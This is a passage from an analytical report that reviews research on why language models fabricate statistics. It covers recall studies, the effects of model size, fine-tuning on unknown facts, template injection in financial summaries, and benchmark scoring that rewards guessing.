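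A model also has to store much more than national statistics. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. A 7B model would have to leave out most of those facts. It is most likely to omit the rare ones, since they have the least influence on training.

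### Tests of recalled statistics

If repetition matters this much, models should do best on statistics that many people write about. Crane, Karra and Soto tested this kind of recall for the American economy in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Total Recall?* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without web search, for quarterly values of four series going back to the 1940s. Its GDP answers varied between repeats even at the lowest randomness setting, so the researchers averaged ten answers for each quarter.

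The table gives the model's typical error (the root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily) in percentage points:

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Growth in industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

For recent decades the model was nearly exact on unemployment and inflation. It followed GDP growth through booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. Errors may be smaller for later decades because there is more text about those decades. But Crane and colleagues acknowledge that the economy was also more volatile in the early decades, so a model that always gave a smoothed value would make larger errors then.

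The errors also roughly doubled for most of the series in the year before April 2024, when the model's training data ended. Books and academic papers about a quarter take months or years to appear, so the model had probably trained on less text about the most recent quarters. Volatility explains this pattern less easily, though the pattern covers only a few quarters.

Revisions caused another kind of error. When Crane and colleagues asked for the final, revised rate of GDP growth, the answers were best described as a weighted average, with 59% of the weight on the revised rate and 41% on the rate first published. If the first estimate was 2.0% and the revised one 3.0%, this average would be about 2.6%, which may never have been an official figure for that quarter. But this result doesn't show whether individual answers were mixtures, because some answers of 2.0% and some of 3.0% could produce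 the same average.

The study measures accuracy, not how often the model would fabricate a figure if it could decline. In early trials the model often gave a range or no answer, so Crane and colleagues told it always to give a single number. They also tested only one model, so their results don't show the effect of size.

WorldBench (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tests recall of World Bank statistics country by country. Error rates were notably higher for lower-income countries, particularly in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to a summary in *BRoverbs* (2025). Having less training text about those countries would help explain this pattern, though statistics that differ between sources could add to the errors. *NaijaFacts* extends this work by asking matched questions across countries and languages, which makes it possible to tell a missing fact from trouble with the language of the question.

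Most of the direct evidence on model size concerns facts in general rather than statistics. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) concludes that factual recall improves with model size and topic frequency. Allen-Zhu and Li cite a benchmark of world knowledge on which Llama's 70B model scored 63.6% and its 7B model 48.9%. The larger model did clearly better but still missed more than a third of the marks.

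### Size and training length under control

A wrong answer from an ordinary model could mean that the fact was never in its training text or that the model failed to store it. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) removed this ambiguity by training models from scratch on a database of facts. Each fact linked a subject to an object, such as an album to one of its tracks or a person to a date of birth (the closest these facts come to statistics). The researchers gave each model a subject and a type of link, and counted its answer as a hallucination if the training data contained no such fact.

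With the data held fixed, larger models hallucinated less, and so did models that trained for longer. Adding more facts to the training data made hallucination more common at any given size and training length, because there was more to memorise. Each fact appeared once per pass through the data, and the models needed 20 or more passes to get close to their lowest hallucination rate. Developers usually make only one or a few passes. Ordinary text repeats popular facts many times within a single pass, but it seldom repeats an obscure statistic.

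Even the largest model, which had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained for 200 passes through about 6.5 million facts, hallucinated on about 5% of the facts in its training data. Greedy decoding reduced this to about 1.5%, so much of the 5% came from random sampling. Every model hallucinated on at least 50% of facts outside the training data.

At the estimated 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model, with 3 million parameters, had room for about 1 bit per fact, and the largest had room for about 500. A date of birth takes about 16 bits. The smallest model therefore could not have stored all the facts, but lack of space can hardly explain the errors that remained in the largest one.

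Reducing hallucinations on the training data to 5% took a model about ten times larger than the usual rules recommend for that amount of data. Those rules are designed to give the best overall prediction for a given amount of computing, but a model can predict text well on average and still get many rare facts wrong.

Hron and colleagues also trained detectors to flag the models' hallucinations. Larger models hallucinated less, but the detectors had more trouble distinguishing their hallucinations from correct answers. A user of a larger model may therefore see fewer fabricated figures but find each one harder to catch, although the experiment did not examine statistics separately from other hallucinations.

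## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not hold

Fine-tuning examples may include correct figures that the model failed to store in pretraining. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 1,000 questions about town surveys, each paired with its true result. One question asks what share of Eastmere's households owned a bicycle in 2023, and the answer is "41.3%". Training makes that answer more probable after that question. But the model has no stored link between Eastmere and 41.3%, and one small update does little to create it.

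The update also makes the model more likely to answer similar questions with a percentage to one decimal place instead of "I don't have that figure". If the next example gives 27.8% for another town, it trains the model towards different digits but the same form of answer. A set of 1,000 such examples reinforces that form 1,000 times but each figure only once. The model can therefore learn to answer with a percentage long before it learns the percentages themselves. If a user then asks about a town that no training text mentioned, the model is likely to make up a figure, even though every fine-tuning example was true.

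A smaller model holds fewer of the facts in a given training set, so the same examples should harm it more. That greater harm is an inference, because most experiments on unknown facts used models of one size, and the few that used several sizes had conflicting results.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the general effect as learning an intelligent "blind guess". A model that can't connect a question to its answer can still lower its training error by predicting what the answers to such questions look like overall. The best blind guess is

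P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples,

where sᵢ is the training answer to example i and L measures how badly P predicts it. P does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best P simply copies the frequencies of the answers, so if 20% of the unfamiliar answers start with a 3, the blind guess should start with a 3 in 20% of cases. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this distribution whenever a question was unfamiliar.

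They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a low probability. In one training set, the answers to all questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's moved towards half B and half C.

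A second experiment used TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions, with three versions of the training set:

| Training answers | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | More and more abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, without regard to familiarity | A mixture that did not change with familiarity |

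The model learned to give wrong answers from a training set whose answers were all true. The last row shows that examples of abstention work only if they are for questions the model can't answer.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of example answers, produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a guess with probability p of being right scores 5p − 3 on average. When abstaining scored −3, guessing was never worse, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, guessing was better only if p was above 0.6, and the model abstained on unfamiliar questions.

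None of these experiments measured fabricated figures. For the town surveys, the blind guess would be a percentage with typical digits, like the "34.2%" from a model that has only seen statistics about other places. Kang and colleagues note that their account covers only entirely unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar. A model might hold a country's unemployment rate for 2022 but not for 2024, and the account does not predict the model's answer for 2024.

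### Learning unknown facts

Before 2024, many researchers suspected that fine-tuning on new facts encourages hallucination. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's pretrained PaLM 2-S model in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Their questions, such as who founded an organisation or where a place is, came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from Wikidata. The answers are mostly names, so the study did not test hallucinated statistics.

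They first had to establish which facts the model held. They put each question to it with ten different prompts, each of which contained four worked examples. For every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 sampled ones, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

| Group | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% |
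| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, sampled answer sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

One unknown question was "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer was Hubbard County, and the model's answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The model already gave plausible kinds of answers without holding the fact, as in the town-survey example, but with places instead of percentages.

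Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new test questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training set), when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. After that, accuracy fell as the model learned more of the unknown facts.

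The relationship was close to a straight line:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

with accuracy in per cent. Take a training set that is half known and half unknown. When the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, the formula gives 40.6%. When it has learned everything, the formula gives 36.4%. The line explained 86% of the variation in accuracy. On types of question that were absent from the training set, the effects had the same signs but were less than half as large, at 3.2 and −3.0.

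Stopping at the peak, which is called *early stopping*, avoided nearly all of this damage. Removing the unknown examples from the training set made almost no difference at that point, but a large difference after 50 epochs. The next table compares the two stopping points for training sets with different contents. The last two columns cover only the test questions that were highly known before fine-tuning.

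| Training set | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | Highly known, early stopping | Highly known, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known facts only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known facts only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

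The longer training did the most damage when every training fact was unknown, but it also did a lot when every fact was weakly known. With a natural mixture, the extra training lowered the score by 1.7 points. A set of obscure statistics could well be closer to the "unknown facts only" row than a set of Wikidata facts would be, but nobody measured that here.

Early stopping also solves only part of the problem. It protects facts that the model already holds, but Gekhman and colleagues' results don't show whether an early-stopped model would abstain when it lacks a fact. They used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, and accuracy scores an abstention and a fabricated answer the same. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the model might not abstain if its training examples always gave an answer.

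### How new facts damage old ones

The errors behind the fall from 95.6% to 55.8% differ from a blind guess about Eastmere because the model answered those questions correctly before the extra training.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in a very small model, with 44 million parameters, trained on biographies of invented people, each with a date of birth and five other attributes. The model first learned how common each value was in the whole population. For a while it learned nothing about individuals, and its predictions were about as good as they could be without that knowledge. Once it began to learn about individuals, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. It was less confident about them than about people in its training data, but still far too confident for a model with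 no information about them.

Fine-tuning on new people then made the model's accuracy on the old ones collapse within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Mixing some of the old biographies into the new training data reduced the final loss but did not prevent the initial fall. Fine-tuning on a subset of the old people caused no collapse, so the new facts were the cause, not further training itself.

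This timing differs from Gekhman and colleagues' result, in which the damage came late in training, as the model learned the unknown facts. Early stopping may explain part of the difference, since it is designed to pick the best point in training. But PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of highly known questions correctly after several epochs on unknown facts alone, so the early collapse may be specific to a tiny model trained only on biographies.

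Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, studied why models forget known facts when fine-tuned on unknown ones. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Its accuracy on other known facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level.

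They considered three explanations:

- The model picks up a habit of answering whether or not it holds the fact. Any unknown facts should then do similar damage.
- The new facts use up the model's storage. The damage should then grow with the number of new facts, whatever they are about.
- The new facts interfere with old facts that the model represents in a similar way. The damage should then depend on how similar they are.

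To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had city-like names made by recombining parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had arbitrary codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both sets used the same question, countries and training method, and the model learned all the new facts in each. With a million new facts, training on the city-like names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points. Training on the codes lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale from a thousand facts to a million.

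Limited storage was already a doubtful explanation. A million codes and their countries take about 40 million bits, while a 1.5B-parameter model can store about 3 billion bits by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter.

In a further test, Kaplan and colleagues used 10,000 new facts and intermediate kinds of names, in which codes replaced one or two tokens. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representation of real cities (1 means the two point in the same direction).

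| Invented place names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this order with a simple model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a *key*, which is a list of numbers that represents it. The memory gives every possible answer a score for that key and returns the answer with the highest score. Training on a new fact changes the scores for an old subject by

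change in score = learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the new key and the old key

Suppose that one update on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece for Bergadena by 1.0. If the keys for Bergadena and Milan have an overlap of 0.7, the same update raises the score of Greece for Milan by 0.7. If the overlap is 0.1, the increase is only 0.1. After many such updates, Greece may overtake Italy as the answer for Milan. Facts that the model held only weakly are at greater risk because the right answer starts with a smaller lead. Kaplan and colleagues found this pattern too. Facts that the model had answered correctly with only some prompts lost about 21 points, compared with 13 for highly known facts. They treat the memory model as qualitative, so it predicts which facts lose more but not how much more.

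The kind of answer made little difference. With invented countries or codes as answers instead of real countries, city-like place names still lowered scores by 38 to 41 points, and coded place names lowered them by 4. This suggests that figures as answers might do similar damage, though the experiment did not include any. If the damage depends on how similar the subjects are, statistics could be especially vulnerable, because many have nearly identical descriptions, such as the share of Eastmere households with a bicycle and the share with a car.

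### Evidence from years

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, included numbers among the answers. They invented 3,000 people and gave each a year of birth, a year of death, a university and a subject of study. They used extra pretraining to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. In each of four further runs, they replaced the training examples for one attribute with examples about people the model had never seen.

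| Attribute | Accuracy after training on known facts | Accuracy when that attribute's training facts were unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Year of death | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Subject of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy fell by half or more for every attribute, and years did no worse than the others. Years are not statistics, but they are the closest thing to figures in these experiments. Accuracy fell mainly on the attribute used in training. For example, training on unknown years of birth lowered accuracy on years of death only from 65.0% to 61.8%.

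Dang and colleagues also varied the share of unknown facts within one attribute. When some known examples of the attribute remained, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known examples, even a small number of unknown facts did severe damage. This could matter for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own reports. The model may already know most of the general facts in those reports but almost none of the figures, so the overall share of unknown facts could look harmless.

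The errors spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. Dang and colleagues trained the model on one question form with unknown facts, such as whether a person's birth year is odd, and tested it on variants. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions with similar wording but a different meaning, such as whether the year is even, and by 6.7% on questions with the same meaning but different wording. Kaplan and colleagues' city-like names resemble real names in both spelling and meaning, so their experiment doesn't show which resemblance caused the interference. Questions about statistics tend to use the same few phrases, so errors may spread among them too.

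The studies disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the person's name after training on unknown facts, and that keeping the attention layers' output close to its earlier state reduced the errors. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed, and they reproduced the forgetting in a toy network with no attention layers. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit better with damage to the feed-forward layers, because freezing those layers largely eliminated the forgetting. Keeping the model's output probabilities close to their earlier values also largely eliminated it.

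All these experiments use training sets with far more unknown facts than a typical instruction-tuning dataset. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 15,000 examples from one such dataset, Alpaca, its accuracy on known facts first rose from 82.1% to 86.9% and then fell to 79.5%. The test had 229 questions, so the model ended up with about six fewer right answers than before fine-tuning. Developers often use LoRA to tune small models with fewer computing resources. In the main experiment, it left accuracy on known facts at 81% to 83%, compared with 78% for full fine-tuning.

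### Does a smaller model suffer more?

Fine-tuning on unknown facts would make smaller models fabricate more than larger ones only if smaller models know fewer of the facts in the same training set, and the extra unknown facts cause extra fabrication. The first condition is likely, because smaller models recall fewer facts. The number of unknown facts certainly depends on the model. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that 42.5% of a set of 169,164 questions were unknown to Qwen2-7B, against 39.8% for LLaMA3-8B. But these models are almost the same size and come from different companies, so the gap is little evidence of an effect of size.

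Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, came closer to testing the whole inference by training a small model on answers suited to a larger one. They gave the TriviaQA training questions to two pretrained models, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B. If a model's response contained a correct answer, that answer became the training label. Otherwise the label was "I don't know". This produced one set of labels that matched what the 7B model could answer and another that matched what the 13B model could. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on each set separately.

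The labels from the 13B model don't fit the 7B model in two ways. Some give an answer that the 7B model lacks, which should teach it to guess. Others are "I don't know" where the 7B model has the answer, which should teach it to withhold answers it has. Wee and Baghdadi tested both tuned models on 17,524 new questions after each of five epochs. The error share is the percentage of answers that are wrong, excluding "I don't know" responses.

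| Epoch | Wrong answers, 7B labels | Wrong answers, 13B labels | Increase | Error share, 7B labels | Error share, 13B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 1,168 | 73% | 8.6% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 1,072 | 1,546 | 44% | 13.2% | 16.4% |
| 3 | 704 | 1,459 | 107% | 8.7% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 643 | 2,150 | 234% | 8.4% | 21.4% |
| 5 | 426 | 1,134 | 166% | 6.1% | 13.2% |

The increase averaged 125% but ranged from 44% to 234%, so the average is a rough figure. Still, training on the 13B labels led to more wrong answers at every epoch.

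At epoch 5, the model with its own labels gave 426 wrong answers, 6,614 right ones and 10,484 abstentions. With the 13B labels, it gave 1,134 wrong answers, 7,475 right ones and 8,915 abstentions. It answered 22% more questions with the 13B labels, but the share of its answers that were wrong more than doubled, from 6.1% to 13.2%. Most of the increase in wrong answers came from this lower accuracy rather than from answering more often.

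This supports the idea that training on answers beyond a model's knowledge teaches it to guess. It does not show that small models fabricate more than large ones, because both tuned models had 7 billion parameters. Wee and Baghdadi did not tune the 13B model on either set of labels or report how often the 7B model was wrong before tuning. A user might prefer the model tuned on the 13B labels, since it gave more right answers. Few TriviaQA answers are statistics. Its answer lists also omit some correct answers, so a few answers marked wrong may have been right.

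A second possible cause is that the 13B model answered more of the training questions correctly, so its labels contained fewer examples of "I don't know". Wee and Baghdadi think this probably explains the fall in abstentions. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of such labels from that of their fit to the 7B model, because the two changed together. But Kang and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment held the number of "I don't know" labels fixed and found that their placement mattered.

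Kang and colleagues found a similar effect with *reward models*, which score answers during reinforcement learning. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B scored unfamiliar claims much too high when its training examples came from the more capable GPT-3.5, but not when they came from Llama 2 7B itself. They used each reward model to train Llama 2 7B to write biographies. In those biographies, 53% of the claims were true with the GPT-3.5 examples and 64% with Llama's own. This result covers facts in general, not just statistics, but it is another case in which material from a more knowledgeable model led a 7B model to make more false claims.

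Tuning small and large models on the same number of unknown facts shows whether size matters apart from how much each model already knows. When Kaplan and colleagues repeated their main experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, unknown facts lowered accuracy on known ones by 11 to 12 points compared with training on known facts alone. The drop was about 18 points for the 1.5B model. This suggests that larger models lose somewhat less accuracy on known facts from the same number of unknown ones.

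Dang and colleagues found no such protection in larger models. Training for one epoch on unknown facts about one attribute reduced accuracy on that attribute by 52% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, relative to accuracy with known facts. The reduction was 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B, which were also trained for one epoch but at half the learning rate. The larger models may have learned more of the new facts in that epoch, which would also have caused more interference. Because the learning rates and model generations differed, it is unsafe to conclude that size increases the damage.

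A larger model's advantage should therefore depend on whether the figures in the training set have been published. It probably already holds more of the published statistics, so fewer of those examples will teach it to guess. But a 7B model and a 70B model both start without a company's unpublished sales figures, and the larger model's better knowledge of the world gives it little protection against learning to guess from them.

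## Fine-tuning that teaches a model to include figures and to answer

In the Nvidia example, further training seems to have taught the model to include certain figures in a summary, whether or not the excerpt gives them. Before that training, the model had kept to the excerpt. Gaps in its knowledge do not explain the false summary, because the excerpt was in the prompt and the model needed no stored facts to summarise it.

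Fine-tuning on accurate examples could teach a model to make up figures. Suppose a company tunes a model on 1,000 extracts from annual reports, each paired with a summary. Every extract gives the operating cash flow, and every summary repeats it accurately. Training then makes the words "operating cash flow of USD" more probable in a summary, and it makes the model better at copying the amount that follows. But no example shows what to do when an extract gives no cash flow. The model is likely to write the usual words anyway, and since a number almost always follows them, it makes one up when it has none to copy.

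### Three tuned versions of one model

Li and Liu tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on three different sets of financial examples.

| Version | Training examples |
|---|---|
| Language-tuned | About 1,000 writing tasks (summaries, lists of key points, lists of risk factors) |
| Mixed | 1,000 writing tasks, 500 questions and answers about finance, 2,000 calculations |
| Language-tuned, larger set | 3,500 writing tasks |

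Each version was trained once on each of its examples. At 16 examples per update, 1,000 examples give only about 63 updates, so any changes in the model happened quickly.

The starting model and the tuned versions then summarised the same 240 inputs with greedy decoding. Of these, 160 were synthetic and 80 came from real annual filings. Half of each kind contained absolute amounts, such as sums of money. The other half contained no absolute amounts, though some had percentages. A faithful summary of an input from this second half would therefore contain no absolute amounts.

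Li and Liu sorted unsupported claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Amounts with a currency marker, such as "USD 1.3 billion", are the easiest, and amounts without one, such as "3.3 billion", are harder. The hardest are unsupported percentages and claims that only imply a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels". The table gives the share of summaries in which Li and Liu's program flagged at least one claim.

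| Version | Amounts with a currency marker | Amounts without one | Implied quantities and percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Language-tuned | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Mixed | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |
| Language-tuned, larger set | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |

The abstract gives 98% for the mixed version, but the main text and tables give 90.8%, which matches their count of 218 summaries out of 240. The paper compares some results with its "original findings", so the 98% probably comes from an earlier draft.

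The currency column is the most reliable because the two human annotators agreed closely on currency amounts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is full agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The program's false alarms were mostly in the starting model's summaries, so the real effect of tuning may be slightly larger than the table shows.

The other two columns add little. For inputs with no amounts, the program found currency amounts in nearly every summary by the language-tuned version, but amounts without a marker in none of them. These results are inconsistent, because "USD 3.3 billion" contains "3.3 billion". For inputs with amounts, the two rules flagged equal numbers of summaries, 83 for the language-tuned version and 110 for the mixed one. So the second column repeats the first with half of the inputs missing. The annotators' results support this, since 32 of the 34 amounts without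 a marker that the program missed were in summaries of inputs with no amounts.

In the third column, the starting model looks worse than any tuned version. Li and Liu attribute this to false alarms on faithful phrases like "remained stable". Even their human annotators agreed only moderately at this level (kappa = 0.45). Their claim that tuning reduces restraint at all levels therefore depends on the currency amounts.

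The third column may also miss invented percentages, because the program accepts a claim if its key word appears anywhere in the input. The Nvidia excerpt mentions "growth", so the tuned model's invented "growth of 13%" could pass.

### Did arithmetic training make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that training on numerical tasks increases fabrication. The average supports this conclusion, since the mixed version's 90.8% is higher than the language-tuned version's 82.5%, a statistically significant difference over the 240 inputs. But the results differ greatly between kinds of input. The next table gives the number of summaries in which the program flagged a currency amount.

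| Input | Starting model | Language-tuned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts (80) | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Real filings, no amounts (40) | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Synthetic, with amounts (80) | 0 | 47 | 76 |
| Real filings, with amounts (40) | 14 | 36 | 34 |

The first two rows contain the study's strongest evidence. Their inputs contained no amounts to copy, so the program was unlikely to count a copied amount as invented. The starting model wrote a currency amount in 1 of 120 summaries, and the language-tuned version did so in 116.

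The mixed version did worse than the language-tuned version only on synthetic inputs with amounts, where the number of flagged summaries rose from 47 to 76. On real filings it did better, with 62 of 80 summaries flagged against 72. When the inputs are grouped by whether they contained amounts, the share of flagged summaries rose from 69.2% to 91.7% for inputs with amounts and fell from 96.7% to 90.0% for those without.

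The synthetic inputs with amounts were short tables of figures, and the calculation examples also came from financial tables. The mixed version may have learned to calculate from a table when asked only to summarise it, and the program could count a correct result as fabricated. This is only a possibility, because Li and Liu do not say how many of the flagged amounts were correct calculations.

Li and Liu tuned a version on the larger set of 3,500 writing tasks to check whether extra training alone explained the mixed version's higher fabrication rate. This version's rate was 64.6%, 26.2 percentage points below the mixed version's. They take this as evidence that the kind of data matters, not the amount.

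The comparison has a serious flaw. The version with the larger set often repeated one sentence until it reached the length limit, including on all 27 synthetic inputs in Li and Liu's sample. The repeated sentence was mostly accurate and left no room for other figures, true or false. Li and Liu accept that this lowers the 64.6%. It must also change the 26.2-point gap, which is calculated from that percentage, although they say the gap is unaffected.

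The effect of arithmetic training by itself is also unknown. The mixed set included 500 questions and answers about finance as well as the calculations. Li and Liu trained a version on calculations alone, but they tested it only on calculations.

The starting model got none of the 50 calculations in the calculation test right, yet it almost never invented an amount in a summary. Poor arithmetic therefore cannot be what makes a model fabricate figures in this task, and better arithmetic would probably not prevent it.

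### Template injection

Li and Liu found the same phrases and figures in summaries of unrelated inputs. They call this *template injection*, meaning that the model inserts a phrase or figure it memorised in fine-tuning, regardless of the input.

| Phrase | Language-tuned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| "operating cash flow of USD" | 97% | 80% |
| "USD 3.3 billion" | 37% | 2% |
| "USD 1033 million" | 28% | 0% |
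| "USD 138 million" | 18% | 27% |
| "USD 1.3 billion" | 14% | 24% |
| "USD 1011 million" | 0% | 50% |
| "growth of 11%" | 9% | 20% |

None of these phrases appeared in the starting model's summaries. The two tuned versions tended to produce different amounts, so the amounts must depend in some way on the training examples.

The cash-flow phrase differs from the rest of the table because it is only wording, and the amount after it may be correct. The language-tuned version used at least one of the listed phrases in all 80 of its summaries of synthetic inputs with amounts, but the program flagged an unsupported amount in only 47. In the other 33, the model had presumably copied a real amount into its usual sentence. This is the result to expect from the example of the 1,000 extracts, in which the model learns to write the sentence every time and copies the amount only if there is one.

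It is less certain that the model memorised the amounts. Li and Liu list eight recurring amounts and two recurring growth rates, and all ten use only the digits 0, 1, 3 and 8. A model that had memorised varied amounts would probably use other digits too. Greedy decoding could also explain the pattern. If the training amounts varied widely, the tuned model might only slightly prefer some digits over others, but greedy decoding would still pick the preferred digit every time. That could produce figures like 1011 and 1111 even if neither was in the training set. The evidence from Shao and colleagues on this explanation is mixed, because they found that Mistral-7B writes the digit 1 too often but 8 too rarely.

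If the model memorised "USD 1011 million", that amount should appear in the training examples, and the model should still write it often when tokens are sampled at random. If greedy decoding produced it instead, sampling should give many different amounts. The summaries would then contain as many fabricated figures as before, but with no noticeable pattern.

Li and Liu's appendix describes the writing tasks as synthetic and designed to avoid "confounding numerical cues", but it doesn't list the figures in them, so it doesn't settle the question. Still, a model that mentions a cash flow in dollars in 97% of its summaries was probably trained on summaries that did the same. Li and Liu leave the origin of the templates to future work, though they have published the scripts that generated the training data, so somebody could check.

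A list of known phrases would not catch every fabrication. The mixed version produced 33 summaries with none of the phrases that Li and Liu looked for, and 16 of those still had a flagged amount.

Tuning did improve the model at other tasks. On an automatic scale from 1 to 5, with ten test items per task, the language-tuned version's score rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for lists of key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for lists of risk factors. Its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, a drop that a bank would have missed if it had tested the model only on lists.

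### Tests that reward guessing

Fine-tuning can also affect whether a model answers at all. A developer who wants a high score on a test will prefer the version of a model that gets more answers right, and most tests mark an abstention the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but its marking scheme may still rate an abstention below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

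If a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including an abstention, scores 0, a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average. Guessing therefore has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, and the same score when it has none.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a stated confidence threshold t. A right answer still scores 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

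p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A model that maximises its score should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold and abstain when it is below.

If the threshold is 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.) When the model is 20% confident in a figure, answering scores 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, so the model should abstain. Without a penalty, the same guess scores +0.2 on average.

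| Confidence in the figure | No penalty | t = 0.5 (lose 1) | t = 0.75 (lose 3) | t = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment suggests that rewards of this kind can change a model's behaviour, at least on general questions. Their model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining was penalised as much as a wrong answer, and abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

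The incentive to guess is weaker for an exact statistic than for a multiple-choice question. A blind choice among four options is right 25% of the time. The model in the Eastmere example gave "34.2%" a probability of about 0.003, so that guess would earn a point about three times in a thousand. Such rare rewards may not teach a model much on their own. It seems more likely that a model learns to answer on questions where a guess is more often right, then does the same when somebody asks for a statistic. A test that accepts approximate figures would reward guessed statistics more often.

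The scoring argument shows which strategy scores best on a test, but not how far developers' training pushes models towards it. Some evidence suggests that training has an effect. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

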